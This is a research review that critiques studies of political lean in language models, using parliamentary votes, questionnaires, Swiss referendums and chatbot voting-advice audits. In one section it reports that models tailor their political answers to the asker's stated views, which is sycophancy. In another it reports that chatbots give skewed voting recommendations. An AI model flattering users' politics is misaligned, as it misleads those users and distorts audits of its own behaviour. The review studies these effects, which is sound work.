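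Errors in these studies do not simply increase with distance from the United States. In *Introducing HALC* (2025), models coded German-language manifestos about as reliably as human crowd workers, but had more trouble with American ones. *Llama meets EU* (2024) reports on versions of Llama further trained on speeches by political groups in the European Parliament. The version trained on the far-left group's speeches gave answers slightly more favourable to the EU than the group's real positions. Accuracy was also lower for national parties in the centre-right European People's Party (EPP). The paper attributes this to the breadth of the EPP alliance, since one position cannot describe all its members.

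Newer models may be better at reproducing a country's legal forms than at explaining its politics. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, had six models write the official justification for 15 Romanian bills. The texts by GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the real ones. But for bills with an unusual political background, all the models gave plausible but invented reasons. Lucau and Voicu argue that this lack of political context is a bigger risk for legislators than a stable political lean, but they did not measure lean, so their results don't show which risk is bigger.

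### Votes in three parliaments

Because the CHES experts do not rate language models, *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) places models on the CHES scales by having them vote on the same motions as the parties. Its benchmark, PoliBias, contains thousands of motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments, compared with the few dozen statements in a voting advice application. It includes every motion from the chosen period, so no editor selects the topics.

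Chen and colleagues removed the introductions and arguments from the motions and kept only the clauses that state what each motion asks for. They told each model to vote for or against and to answer with nothing else. In the Spanish test, the models could also abstain, as members of the Spanish Congress can.

Chen and colleagues then related the parties' votes to their CHES positions. Each party has a list of votes, coded as +1 for and −1 against, and two CHES scores, for economic left-right and GAL-TAN. With thousands of motions and at most 15 parties, an ordinary regression would have infinitely many solutions that fit the data perfectly. They therefore used partial least squares, which first condenses the votes into a few components that vary together with the CHES scores. They fitted the regression to the parties alone, then used it to predict the models' positions from their votes.

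To check the method, they left out one party at a time and predicted its position from the others. The votes accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the parties' scores. The results for the models were:

| | Netherlands | Norway | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motions | 2,701 (2022–2024) | 10,584 (2018–2024) | 2,480 (2016–2025) |
| Parties | 15 | 9 | 10 |
| Models' position on the CHES scales | Economic 4–6, GAL-TAN 5–6 | Further left and closer to GAL than in the Netherlands | Slightly further right economically than in the other two countries |
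| Nearest parties on the map | D66, GreenLeft–Labour and Volt economically; DENK, Christian Union and CDA culturally | Labour, Socialist Left, Red Party, Greens | Socialists (PSOE), Catalan parties ERC and Junts |
| Highest voting agreement | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Red Party, Socialist Left, Greens | Left-wing parties |
| Lowest voting agreement | Party for Freedom (PVV), Forum for Democracy | Conservatives, Progress Party | People's Party, Vox |

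The order of agreement matches the German questionnaire results. In Norway and Spain, models also agreed very little with the main conservative party, whereas GPT-4o's agreement with the CDU was close to chance. The two kinds of score are not directly comparable, so the difference does not necessarily mean that models disagree more with conservatives in Norway than in Germany.

The models Chen and colleagues tested were all small or old by January 2026, when their paper appeared, so describing the results as a regularity of "current-generation" models is too generous. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral, Falcon 3, Gemma 2, an early DeepSeek, Llama 2 and Llama 3. They added NorskGPT for Norway and Águila for Spain. Mistral failed to give a usable answer to 15% of the Dutch motions.

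The wording of the prompt changed some votes, especially those of the smaller models, but not the overall pattern. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini gave nearly all of their answers with a probability close to 100%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as strong ideological commitment, but it is weak evidence of that. Denney and DiGiuseppe found that GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 1% or above 99% in 74% of its party comparisons, and they cite research showing that post-training tends to make models overconfident.

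### The Dutch anomaly

In the Netherlands, the two measures seem to contradict each other. The models agree far more with GreenLeft–Labour and the Party for the Animals than with the far right, but on the GAL-TAN axis those two parties are at 1–2 and the models are at 5–6. Taken literally, the models' position would mean that they share the cultural views of Christian democrats.

This may be partly because the models also agree closely with DENK, which is left-wing on economic questions but much less culturally progressive than the other two. A more general explanation is that the regression starts from the parties' average position and moves a voter away from it only as far as the voter's choices follow the pattern that separates the parties. Votes that don't follow the pattern mostly cancel out.

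A simple case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are only two parties, one at 1 and the other at 9, and consider only the motions on which they disagree. The regression then reduces to:

position = 5 + 4 × (share of votes with the party at 9 − share of votes with the party at 1)

A voter who decides by coin toss scores 5. A voter who sides with the progressive party 60% of the time scores 5 + 4 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 4.2, which looks moderate even though the voter agrees most with the progressive party. The score is near the centre because the votes are inconsistent, and the voter may not hold a single moderate view.

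The real regression uses more parties and two scales, but it has the same tendency. Four Dutch parties are at 1–2 on the GAL-TAN axis and several religious and far-right parties are towards the other end, so the average is probably around 5, where the models are. The models' economic scores of 4–6 are also around the middle of the scale, although Chen and colleagues call them centre-left.

Neither of the paper's checks rules this out. The test that left out one party at a time shows that the regression works for parties, which vote in disciplined and fairly predictable ways, but a small language model may not vote that way. Chen and colleagues also tried ridge regression and got similar placements, but ridge regression pulls predictions towards the average too. A better check would be to use the regression to place an artificial voter that votes at random. If this voter also scored 5–6, we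 could learn almost nothing about the models' cultural views from their Dutch GAL-TAN scores.

The Norwegian result is more convincing because the models are close to the progressive parties despite any pull towards the average. In Spain, the models form a nearly straight diagonal line on the map. This would be expected if they differed mainly in one respect, such as how consistently they vote with the left or how often they vote in favour, and not in separate economic and cultural views. Coordinates are also hard to compare between countries, since a 5 from Dutch experts may not mean the same as a 5 from Spanish ones.

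*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which also tests models on Swiss referendums, builds its political map from the answers of 184 Swiss parliamentarians instead of a handful of parties. The larger reference group makes the map more reliable, but a model whose answers follow no politician's pattern could still be placed near the middle.

### Voting yes in the European Parliament

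A weakness of agreement scores is that a model that votes for almost everything will agree most with the parties that do the same. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested models on 47 important votes from 2024, describing each proposal through speeches by the political groups' representatives, in random order and without names. When they were not instructed to play a politician, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B voted for all but four of the proposals, and Llama 3.1 8B for all but one.

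Their votes were closest to those of the Socialists and Democrats (S&D) and the liberal group Renew, which Kreutner and colleagues take as further evidence of a centre-left lean. But 77% of the members' real votes were also in favour, and these two groups belonged to the coalition that usually won. A program that always printed "for" would presumably also be close to them, and four votes against are too few to show an ideology.

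About two thirds of the speeches supported the proposals, which may have encouraged the models to vote yes. To test this, Kreutner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B rewrite every speech to argue the opposite. Llama's votes in favour fell from 43 to 32 out of 47, while those of the two Qwen models did not change. So the arguments affect some models, but the models still tend strongly to vote yes even when most of the speeches oppose the proposals.

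The study mainly aimed to simulate the members. The prompt gave the model a member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, and asked how this person would vote. Llama 3.1 70B reached a weighted F1 score of 0.793, compared with 0.666 for always answering "for". This measure combines the share of predicted votes that were right with the share of real votes the model found. The predictions were best for S&D, Renew and the Greens and worst for groups at both ends of the spectrum.

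With the reversed speeches, the simulated members of the outer groups switched to voting against much more often, while those of S&D, Renew and the Greens hardly changed. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that a model holds a persona's position less firmly when that position differs from the model's own. The habit of voting yes could also explain the difference, because the centrist personas usually vote yes anyway. Kreutner and colleagues also acknowledge that the rewritten speeches differed from the originals in length and style.

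In *Demographics and Democracy*, Yang, Han and Baldwin ran a similar test on a larger and better balanced set of votes, half of which were against. They gave five models a member's speech and asked how the speaker had voted. GPT-4o predicted about 88% of votes correctly for both Renew and S&D, 86% for the far-right group Identity and Democracy, 75% for the far left and 66% for the Greens.

Yang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a left-centrist bias, but the figures for GPT-4o do not fit that description well. GPT-4o was 20 percentage points more accurate for the far right than for the Greens, which would not be expected of a model that favoured the left. Accuracy here mainly measures how easy it is to infer a vote from a speech, and far-right speakers may state their opposition more directly. When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches and left only the topic and the member's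 gender, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 3B predicted "for" almost every time.

This habit could also raise agreement with the left in PoliBias. The four Dutch parties that the models agreed with most were all in opposition from 2022 to 2024, and opposition parties often support each other's motions against the government. The habit is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because Forum for Democracy was also in opposition and had some of the lowest agreement. Comparing the models with a simulated voter that supports every motion would show how much the habit could explain, but Chen and colleagues do not report this comparison.

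### The same motion under another party's name

Chen and colleagues' other experiment is less vulnerable to these problems. They gave the models each motion again and attributed it to every party in the parliament in turn, regardless of which party had proposed it. Their index for each party is the change in the share of votes in favour compared with the version that named no party. If a model supports 70% of the motions without a name and 62% when they supposedly come from Vox, the index is −8%. The motion's text stays the same, so only the party's name can cause the difference.

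Party names lowered support for motions most clearly when the party was on the right: the PVV, Forum for Democracy, the liberal-conservative VVD and the Calvinist SGP in the Netherlands, the Conservatives and the Progress Party in Norway, and the People's Party and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this effect in all three countries. The positive effects of left-wing parties' names were smaller and less consistent. The models' tendency to vote yes may account for some of this imbalance, since support that starts at 95% of motions can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95. That tendency cannot explain why the names of right-wing parties lower support more than those of left-wing parties.

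The smaller models were more erratic. Llama 2 supported motions more often when they were attributed to almost any Spanish party, and Mistral reacted negatively to nearly all Norwegian parties but to few Dutch or Spanish ones. NorskGPT, the model adapted to Norwegian, was more favourable to motions attributed to the Socialist Left and less favourable to those attributed to the Conservatives or the far-left Red Party.

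## Whether the measured lean holds when the question changes

When Chen and colleagues put a different party's name on a motion, some models changed their vote. Other researchers have varied the wording of the question, the permitted answers, the stated politics of the person asking, and the kind of decision the model makes. If a questionnaire score describes a stable trait, none of these variations should change the score much.

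### Wording and forced answers

Much of the early work used the Political Compass Test, a web questionnaire whose 62 statements yield one economic and one social score, each between −10 and +10. It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, ten of which had forced the models to choose. In January 2024 they gave it to ten models without forcing a choice. Mistral 7B gave usable answers most often, but still gave none for a quarter of the statements. Three of the four GPT versions gave no usable answers at all.

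They then forced the models to answer and varied only the opening question. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Mistral's scores shifted about as much. Both shifts were larger than the distance between the test website's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Neither model left the left-libertarian quadrant, though, so the direction of the lean was much more stable than its size.

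Röttger and colleagues also asked the two models to write texts, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each statement. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in the multiple-choice version and mostly disagreed in the written one. No statement showed the opposite change. Most of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right, but a general tendency to disagree in longer texts could also produce this result, depending on how the test words its statements.

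Both models are long obsolete, but newer ones are also sensitive to wording. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues gave the test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other conditions. Most models were left-libertarian on average, but the instructions, language and answer format affected their scores considerably.

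Debevc and colleagues also reconstructed the test's scoring rule by submitting 372 random sets of answers to its website. Only 18 statements count towards the economic score, and changing the answer to one of them from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.1 points on average. Random answers therefore give economic scores with a standard deviation of about 2 points. GPT-3.5's score of −1.5 under one of the wordings above is within that range, so on its own it's weak evidence of an economic lean. A model that always picks the first option, whatever the statement, can also score near the centre once the researcher averages over different orders of the options.

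Models still show a lean when they answer in free text. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write short essays on the 62 statements and used GPT-3.5 to rate each essay's position. GPT-4o came out near the economic centre (−0.4) and moderately libertarian (−3.2), but the newer GPT-5 mini scored −6.2 and −6.3 on the same two axes. They then told the models to write from eight extreme positions. Gemini 2.0 Flash covered 67% of the map and DeepSeek-R1 about 1%. DeepSeek-R1's default score was near the centre, but the model hardly moved when told to take an extreme position, so that score may be weak evidence of its views.

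### European statements, reworded and reversed

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, were stricter about which answers they counted. They collected 239 statements from voting advice applications in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland, and used English translations. For each statement they added paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. A model's answer counted only if it was clear over 30 repetitions, stayed the same for the paraphrases and when the answer options swapped places, and flipped for the negated and opposite versions.

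The models handled paraphrases much better than negations. Ceron and colleagues compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two sets of answers always match, 0 if they match no more than by chance, and can fall as low as −1 if they are always opposed. Llama 2 70B scored 0.89 between original statements and their paraphrases, and six students scored 0.90. The students scored −0.69 between original statements and their negations, and no model got closer to −1 than −0.36. Even the largest models therefore often agreed with both a proposal and its negation. A questionnaire that asks each question only once cannot detect this.

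The models' answers that stayed consistent when the question changed still matched left-wing parties best. A program that agreed with every statement would also have matched left-wing and centre parties more often than right-wing ones, so Ceron and colleagues analysed agreement and disagreement separately. When Llama 2 70B disagreed with a statement, it matched left-wing parties about four times as often as right-wing ones.

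The lean did not extend to every subject. The larger models' answers supported environmental protection, a bigger welfare state and a liberal society, but also law and order. They showed no clear position on migration and moderately favoured restrictive public finances, which are hard to combine with a bigger welfare state. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the models are biased on particular issues but lack a consistent political worldview. That conclusion is reasonable for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, although these models agreed with most of the statements that passed the tests, which may have inflated their support for several policies at once.

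### A smaller lean on a better questionnaire

The Political Compass Test has little documentation, and some of its statements, such as one on astrology, have no obvious connection to politics. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared the test with political questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which social scientists have used for decades. Eleven models replied to 89 statements, each in its original form, reworded, and politically reversed, with ten different introductions. A classifier labelled each reply as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

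Their measure compares a model's answers to left-wing and right-wing statements. For each side, *B* is the share of statements the model agrees with minus the share it disagrees with:

lean = (*B*(right) − *B*(left)) / 2

The result ranges from −1 (left) to +1 (right). If a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, and agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, its lean is (−0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.35. A model that agrees with everything gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so a habit of agreeing does not show up as a political lean.

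No model was clearly on the right. The models furthest to the left were about halfway between the centre and the left end of the scale, and GPT-4 was close to the centre. The Political Compass Test made GPT-3.5 look more left-wing than the survey questions did, and it exaggerated the cultural lean of both Mistral models. The two questionnaires also ranked the models somewhat differently, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.71 on economic questions and 0.60 on cultural ones.

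Faulborn and colleagues found that base models averaged near zero, while the post-trained versions were further left in Llama, Mistral and Falcon, the three families they could compare. This suggests that post-training adds the lean, but the base models' answers varied widely with the prompt. Llama 2 7B appeared strongly right-wing with the introduction "Please respond to the provided statement" and moderately left-wing when asked for its opinion. Ceron and colleagues had left out base models because none gave reliable answers. An average near zero from such answers doesn't establish that a base model is politically neutral.

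The survey questions can also fit European politics poorly. One statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who need not bother with parliament and elections. The method has to label agreement as either left-wing or right-wing, but most Christian Democrats and liberals in Europe would reject the statement as firmly as most Social Democrats. If a model rejects it too, its score shifts left or right even though the answer brings it no closer to one of those parties than to another.

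### The politics of the person asking

GPT-3.5 moved somewhat closer to the CDU/CSU when the user claimed to be Friedrich Merz, and a similar American experiment found far larger effects in newer models. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompt gave no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, but rose only to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

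Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models treat a user who gives no cue about their politics as an academic who wants left-wing answers. When asked which answer such a user wanted, the models named the Democratic one 75% of the time. The models furthest to the left by default also moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), which Törnberg and Schimmel consider a sign of accommodation. But the shift is the new score minus the default score, so a correlation with the default score is likely anyway, and there are only six models. A model that has a left-wing default and also adapts to conservative users would behave in much the same way. Under either explanation, a conservative user who mentions their politics may get very different answers from those in the published tests.

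### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 Swiss referendums

In all these experiments, researchers changed how they asked about opinions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (June 2026), by the independent researcher Joel Barmettler, compared models' opinions with their votes. The models answered a Swiss questionnaire, and some also voted on real referendum proposals.

The questions came from the 2023 parliamentary election version of Smartvote, Switzerland's best-known voting advice application. The possible answers are yes, rather yes, rather no and no. Barmettler left out eight of the 75 questions, which were about how to divide a budget, and asked 72 models the other 67 in German between January 2025 and March 2026. He kept the 66 models that answered enough questions and compared them with 184 elected members of the National Council. The members' parties, from left to right, are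 the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, Die Mitte ("the Centre"), the liberal FDP and the Swiss People's Party.

The result resembles the German ones. Agreement was generally highest with the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest with the People's Party. The models leaned left in nine of 13 policy areas, but not significantly in security, foreign policy, ethics, or democracy and media. This partly confirms, with much newer models, what Ceron and colleagues found about law and order and foreign policy. However, on a map computed from the members' answers, the average model was nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. As with the Dutch votes, this may be partly an artefact of the method.

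Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably in their positions (p = 0.87). This is better evidence than the German comparison of DeepSeek R1 with S1, because it covers 27 model families from five countries. The result applies only to questions in German about Swiss policy, which rarely concern subjects on which the Chinese state demands a particular answer.

For the second test, nine leading models voted on 48 federal proposals from March 2021 to March 2026. Barmettler gave them the official voter booklets in German, French, Italian and Romansh, at three levels of detail: a brief summary, the summary with factual background, and the full text with arguments for and against. The models had to answer only yes or no. He compared the answers with the parties' official voting recommendations, mainly for the brief German version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 98% of the proposals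 in that version, which left eight usable models:

| Model | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh | Same answer in all four languages | Matches the referendum result (German) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83% | 85% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83% | 60% |
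| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81% | 70% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58% | 73% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50% | 71% |

Barmettler ranked the six parties from left to right and correlated this order with each model's agreement with them. A correlation of −1 means that agreement falls at every step to the right. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referendums. The positive average doesn't mean that the models sided with the right, because most of them agreed most with Die Mitte, the fourth party from the left. Agreement of 40%, 45%, 60%, 80%, 75% and 55% from left to right, for example, would give a correlation of +0.6. Claude was closest to the Green Liberals in both tests.

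The correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the differences. On Smartvote, the models agreed with the Social Democrats only 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte, but on the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats. The shift went in the same direction for all eight models, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the models were independent. But the models share a lot of training text and voted on the same proposals, so this calculation overstates how certain we can be that other referendums would give the same result.

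### Why the models moved to the centre

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate over concrete bills with costs. But Smartvote is fairly concrete too. One question proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and Swiss voters rejected a minimum wage of about that level in 2014. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, and the brief referendum texts did not, so the models had not necessarily seen more of the trade-offs when they voted on the referendums.

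If the explanation were right, models should also move towards the centre when they vote on concrete proposals in other countries. The parliamentary votes that Chen and colleagues collected from models show no such move, but those models were older and smaller, so this is not a clean test either.

A preference for the status quo explains part of the result. Grok supported only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral eight. Barmettler classed 23 proposals as progressive and 17 as conservative. Grok voted no on 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral on 78% and 88%. If the left backed all the progressive proposals and opposed all the conservative ones, and the right did the reverse, a voter who always said no would agree with the left on 43% of these proposals and with the right on 58%. That voter would seem to lean right without having any political view.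 The other six models voted yes about half the time or more, so a preference for the status quo cannot explain why they also moved.

It is also unclear whether Grok and Mistral favour existing law or just tend to answer "no". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a tendency towards "no" in English but no clear pattern in German. Asking whether the current law should stay would separate the two explanations. But neither model rejected proposals indiscriminately. The published rates imply that voters had accepted 22 of the 48 proposals, and that every proposal Grok or Mistral supported was among them. If Mistral had chosen its eight at random, the chance that voters had accepted all of them would be less than one in a thousand. The models may have remembered the results or recognised proposals with broad support.

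Memory is the most serious problem for GPT-5.4 and Claude. GPT-5.4 matched the real result in 47 of 48 cases, including 12 of the 13 in which the winning side had 55% or less. A short summary can hardly reveal who will win such a close vote, so the model had probably learned the results from news reports. Memory could also explain the move to the centre, because a model that repeats the results agrees with each party as often as that party was on the winning side, and in Switzerland the centre parties win most often. Barmettler rejects this explanation, arguing that knowing a result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, but it does when the model repeats that result.

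His check for memory compares votes held before and after a model's release. Only Command A and Llama had at least eight votes after release, and both did slightly but not significantly worse on those. The check provides almost no evidence about GPT-5.4 or Claude. He also notes that a model relying on memory should answer consistently in every language, which Llama and Mistral do not. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Claude may be relying on memory, because they are the most consistent across languages and match the results best.

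DeepSeek's votes matched 88% of Die Mitte's recommendations and 89% of the government's, but only 70% of the results, so memory of the results doesn't explain its votes. Barmettler interprets this as centrism rather than deference to authority, but the first two rates are too similar to show which it is. The text came from the government's own booklet, whose wording may have influenced the votes.

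The answer scales differ as well. Reducing four answers to two can reverse which party a model agrees with more, although Barmettler writes that it lowers agreement overall but cannot reverse its direction. Smartvote counts yes as 100, rather yes as 75, rather no as 25 and no as 0, and he scores each pair of answers as 1 − (difference/100)². Suppose a model answers three questions with yes, rather no and rather no. A left-wing party answers yes, rather yes and rather yes, and a right-wing party answers no to all three. The model's agreement is 83% with the left-wing party and 63% with the right-wing one. If "rather yes" becomes yes and "rather no" becomes no, agreement is 33% with the left-wing party and 67% with the right-wing one. Barmettler does not report Smartvote scores recalculated with only two answers, which would show how much this matters.

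He also finds that a model's position on Smartvote doesn't predict how it votes (a correlation of −0.25). With only eight models, this estimate is very uncertain, and their Smartvote positions are so similar that a real connection would be hard to detect. The questionnaire and the referendums also cover different issues. Testing whether the form of the question changes the lean would require giving the same models the same proposal both as a general statement and as a bill, preferably a new one whose result they cannot know.

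### Four languages and many refusals

The Swiss referendums are useful for comparing a model's answers across languages because the official texts have the same content in each. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the proposals, but Mistral did so on only 50%. Llama supported 65% of the proposals in German and 94% in Italian. Mistral supported 17% in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the 82% is based on about 28 answers. It would fall to about 48% if the refusals counted as no.

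German-speaking and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently on European integration, welfare and the army. The models' German and French answers differed no more on proposals that had divided the two groups of cantons than on other proposals. Forty-eight votes are too few to rule out a moderate connection, but the inconsistency looks more like a weakness in handling some languages than an imitation of their speakers.

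Refusals also depended on the language and the amount of text. Gemini's refusals in German fell from 98% with the brief summary to 13% with the full booklet, and it refused 54% of the brief Romansh versions. Grok refused more often with the two longer versions, 50–73% of the time in French and 22–27% in German, compared with under 9% elsewhere. However, Barmettler had demanded a single word, so he counted ambiguous and multi-paragraph replies as refusals. Some of these replies may have discussed the proposal at length, which a voter would not consider a refusal.

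## Which parties chatbots recommend to voters

Voters who consult a chatbot before an election usually want help with their own choice rather than to know how the model would vote. In a recommendation audit, researchers therefore give the chatbot a voter's views, or one concern such as housing, and count how often it recommends each party.

Counting how often a chatbot recommends each party reveals errors only if the researchers know the correct match. Many therefore copy a party's own answers to a voting advice application into the prompt and present them as the user's views. The chatbot should then name that party every time.

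Researchers can score a chatbot's recommendations by hit rate or by recommendation ratio. The hit rate is the share of a party's profiles for which the chatbot names that party. The recommendation ratio divides the number of recommendations a party receives by the number it would receive if every match were correct. If there are ten profiles for each of ten parties and the chatbot names one party 30 times, that party's ratio is 30/10 = 3. A party's ratio can be 1 even when the advice is bad, because the chatbot might name the party ten times and be wrong each time.

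### From opinions to advice

To give good advice, a model needs accurate information about which parties are standing and what they propose, and it has to compare this with the user's views and pick a party. Errors at any of these steps can skew the advice even if the model has no political preference, and picking a single party magnifies them. Suppose a Dutch voter agrees 79% with the liberal party D66 and 78% with GreenLeft–Labour, and the model overestimates everyone's agreement with GreenLeft–Labour by 3 points. It will recommend GreenLeft–Labour to this voter, and to everyone else whose best match is D66 with GreenLeft–Labour less than 3 points behind. With 15 parties, many voters agree almost equally with their top two, so a small error can change the recommendation for many of them.

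In the German questionnaire studies, models' answers agreed least with the AfD's positions and quite closely with the Left's. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) found nearly the reverse order in voting advice. Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose a party for 6,022 survey respondents, based on their views on taxes and social services, immigration, and climate policy, and on how important they found each issue. It picked the AfD about 1.5 times as often as a proximity model, which assigns each voter to the party with the closest positions, and hardly ever picked the Left or BSW. The questionnaire studies tested other models, so these results don't directly compare one model's opinions with its advice.

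Proximity is one reasonable standard, but some political scientists argue that voters prefer the party that takes their side most firmly, even if another party is closer. For example, on a scale from −5 (much more immigration) to +5 (much less), a voter might be at +1, the CDU at +2 and the AfD at +5. The CDU is closer, at a distance of 1 compared with 4 for the AfD. The directional rule instead multiplies the voter's position by the party's, which gives 1 × 2 = 2 for the CDU and 1 × 5 = 5 for the AfD, so the AfD wins. Gemini may have followed something like this rule, which would explain part of the AfD's surplus. It would not explain why the Left did so badly, since the Left also takes firm positions.

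The format of the task may have contributed. Gemini had to fill in the last column of a table with one row per respondent, which could have led it to apply a few fixed rules to the whole table, such as assigning everyone who wants much less immigration to the AfD. Such a rule would miss BSW's natural voters, who want less immigration but also generous social services.

### Two Dutch parties

Before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), compared four chatbots with the voting advice applications Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The chatbots put either Geert Wilders's far-right PVV or GreenLeft–Labour first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. They almost never named the centre-right CDA, the farmers' party BBB, the SGP or DENK, even when the user's views exactly matched one of these parties.

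If each of 15 parties had the same number of profiles, correct matching would give any two of them 13% of the recommendations. The PVV and GreenLeft–Labour later won a combined 30% or so of the vote, so their 56% share of the recommendations is far too high by either standard.

A left-right scale would hide this skew. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports that 30% of recommendations went to the PVV and 25% to GreenLeft–Labour. If the PVV is scored +1, GreenLeft–Labour −1 and every other party 0, the average recommendation is 0.30 − 0.25 = +0.05, which looks almost neutral even though voters in the middle would get bad advice.

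The models' own opinions explain little of which parties the chatbots recommend. In the tests with Dutch parliamentary motions, models agreed closely with DENK, and their agreement with the PVV was among the lowest. Yet the chatbots almost never recommended DENK and recommended the PVV more than any other party. The motion tests used smaller and older models, but that difference could explain the mismatch only if the chatbots' models had the opposite pattern of agreement.

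Party fame fits the results better. The PVV and GreenLeft–Labour had won the most seats at the previous election, in 2023, when the CDA won only five, so chatbots that relied on text from that period would have had much more material about the two large parties. DutchNews.nl reports that the authority blamed outdated and unverifiable training data, and TRT World reports that the authority did not think the bias was deliberate. But fame cannot be the whole explanation, because the liberal-conservative VVD had only one seat fewer than GreenLeft–Labour and had led the government for 13 years, yet it came first much less often.

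The authority said that the two parties "hoovered up" any preference for the right or the left. The chatbots may use the PVV as the standard example of a right-wing party, although it is far from typical of the Dutch right. Euronews (2025) reports that chatbots can also fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues.

### The missing local parties

The Dutch data protection authority's follow-up test, before the municipal elections of March 2026, gives stronger evidence that chatbots favor well-known parties. Local parties, most of which run in only one municipality, won 36% of the vote at the previous municipal elections. ANP's *Chatbots die stemadvies geven, negeren lokale partijen, klaagt AP* reports that when ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok or Mistral gave a first choice, they named a local party 1% of the time.

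That 36% is a vote share, and nobody knows exactly how many recommendations correct matching would have given to local parties, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Local parties have no common ideology, so a model's lean to the left or right cannot easily explain why nearly all of them are missing from the recommendations. The authority points to the training data, which contain relatively little about them. Security.NL's *AP adviseert opnieuw om AI-chatbots niet te gebruiken voor stemadvies* adds that the chatbots could hardly name any specific local parties, which left them few to recommend.

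### Tisza and the age of the training data

Tisza, which won Hungary's 2026 election with a two-thirds majority, had a different problem because it was famous by the time of the test but had become so only recently. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) based its five voter profiles on a draft of Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application.

One prompt asked whom to vote for, and another asked for a percentage match with each party. Liberties put each profile to the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini ten times with both prompts, on 23 and 24 March 2026. It used clean browser sessions and a Hungarian internet address, and collected 5 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 200 replies. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026), a preliminary report, gives these results for the two leading parties when the user asked whom to vote for:

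| Chatbot and profile | Matching party came first | Reply mentioned Tisza | Reply included parties not on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Tisza profile | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Gemini, Tisza profile | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| Gemini, Fidesz profile | 100% | 50% | 90% |

Each row is based on ten replies. ChatGPT missed Tisza in 100% of these tests and in 90% of those in the full study, published in July, which may be a difference of only one reply. The contrast for Gemini is too large to be chance. The evidence for ChatGPT is weaker, because a gap of five hits against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The ten replies also all use the same profile, so they reveal little about how the chatbots treat voters who agree with a party on most issues but not all.

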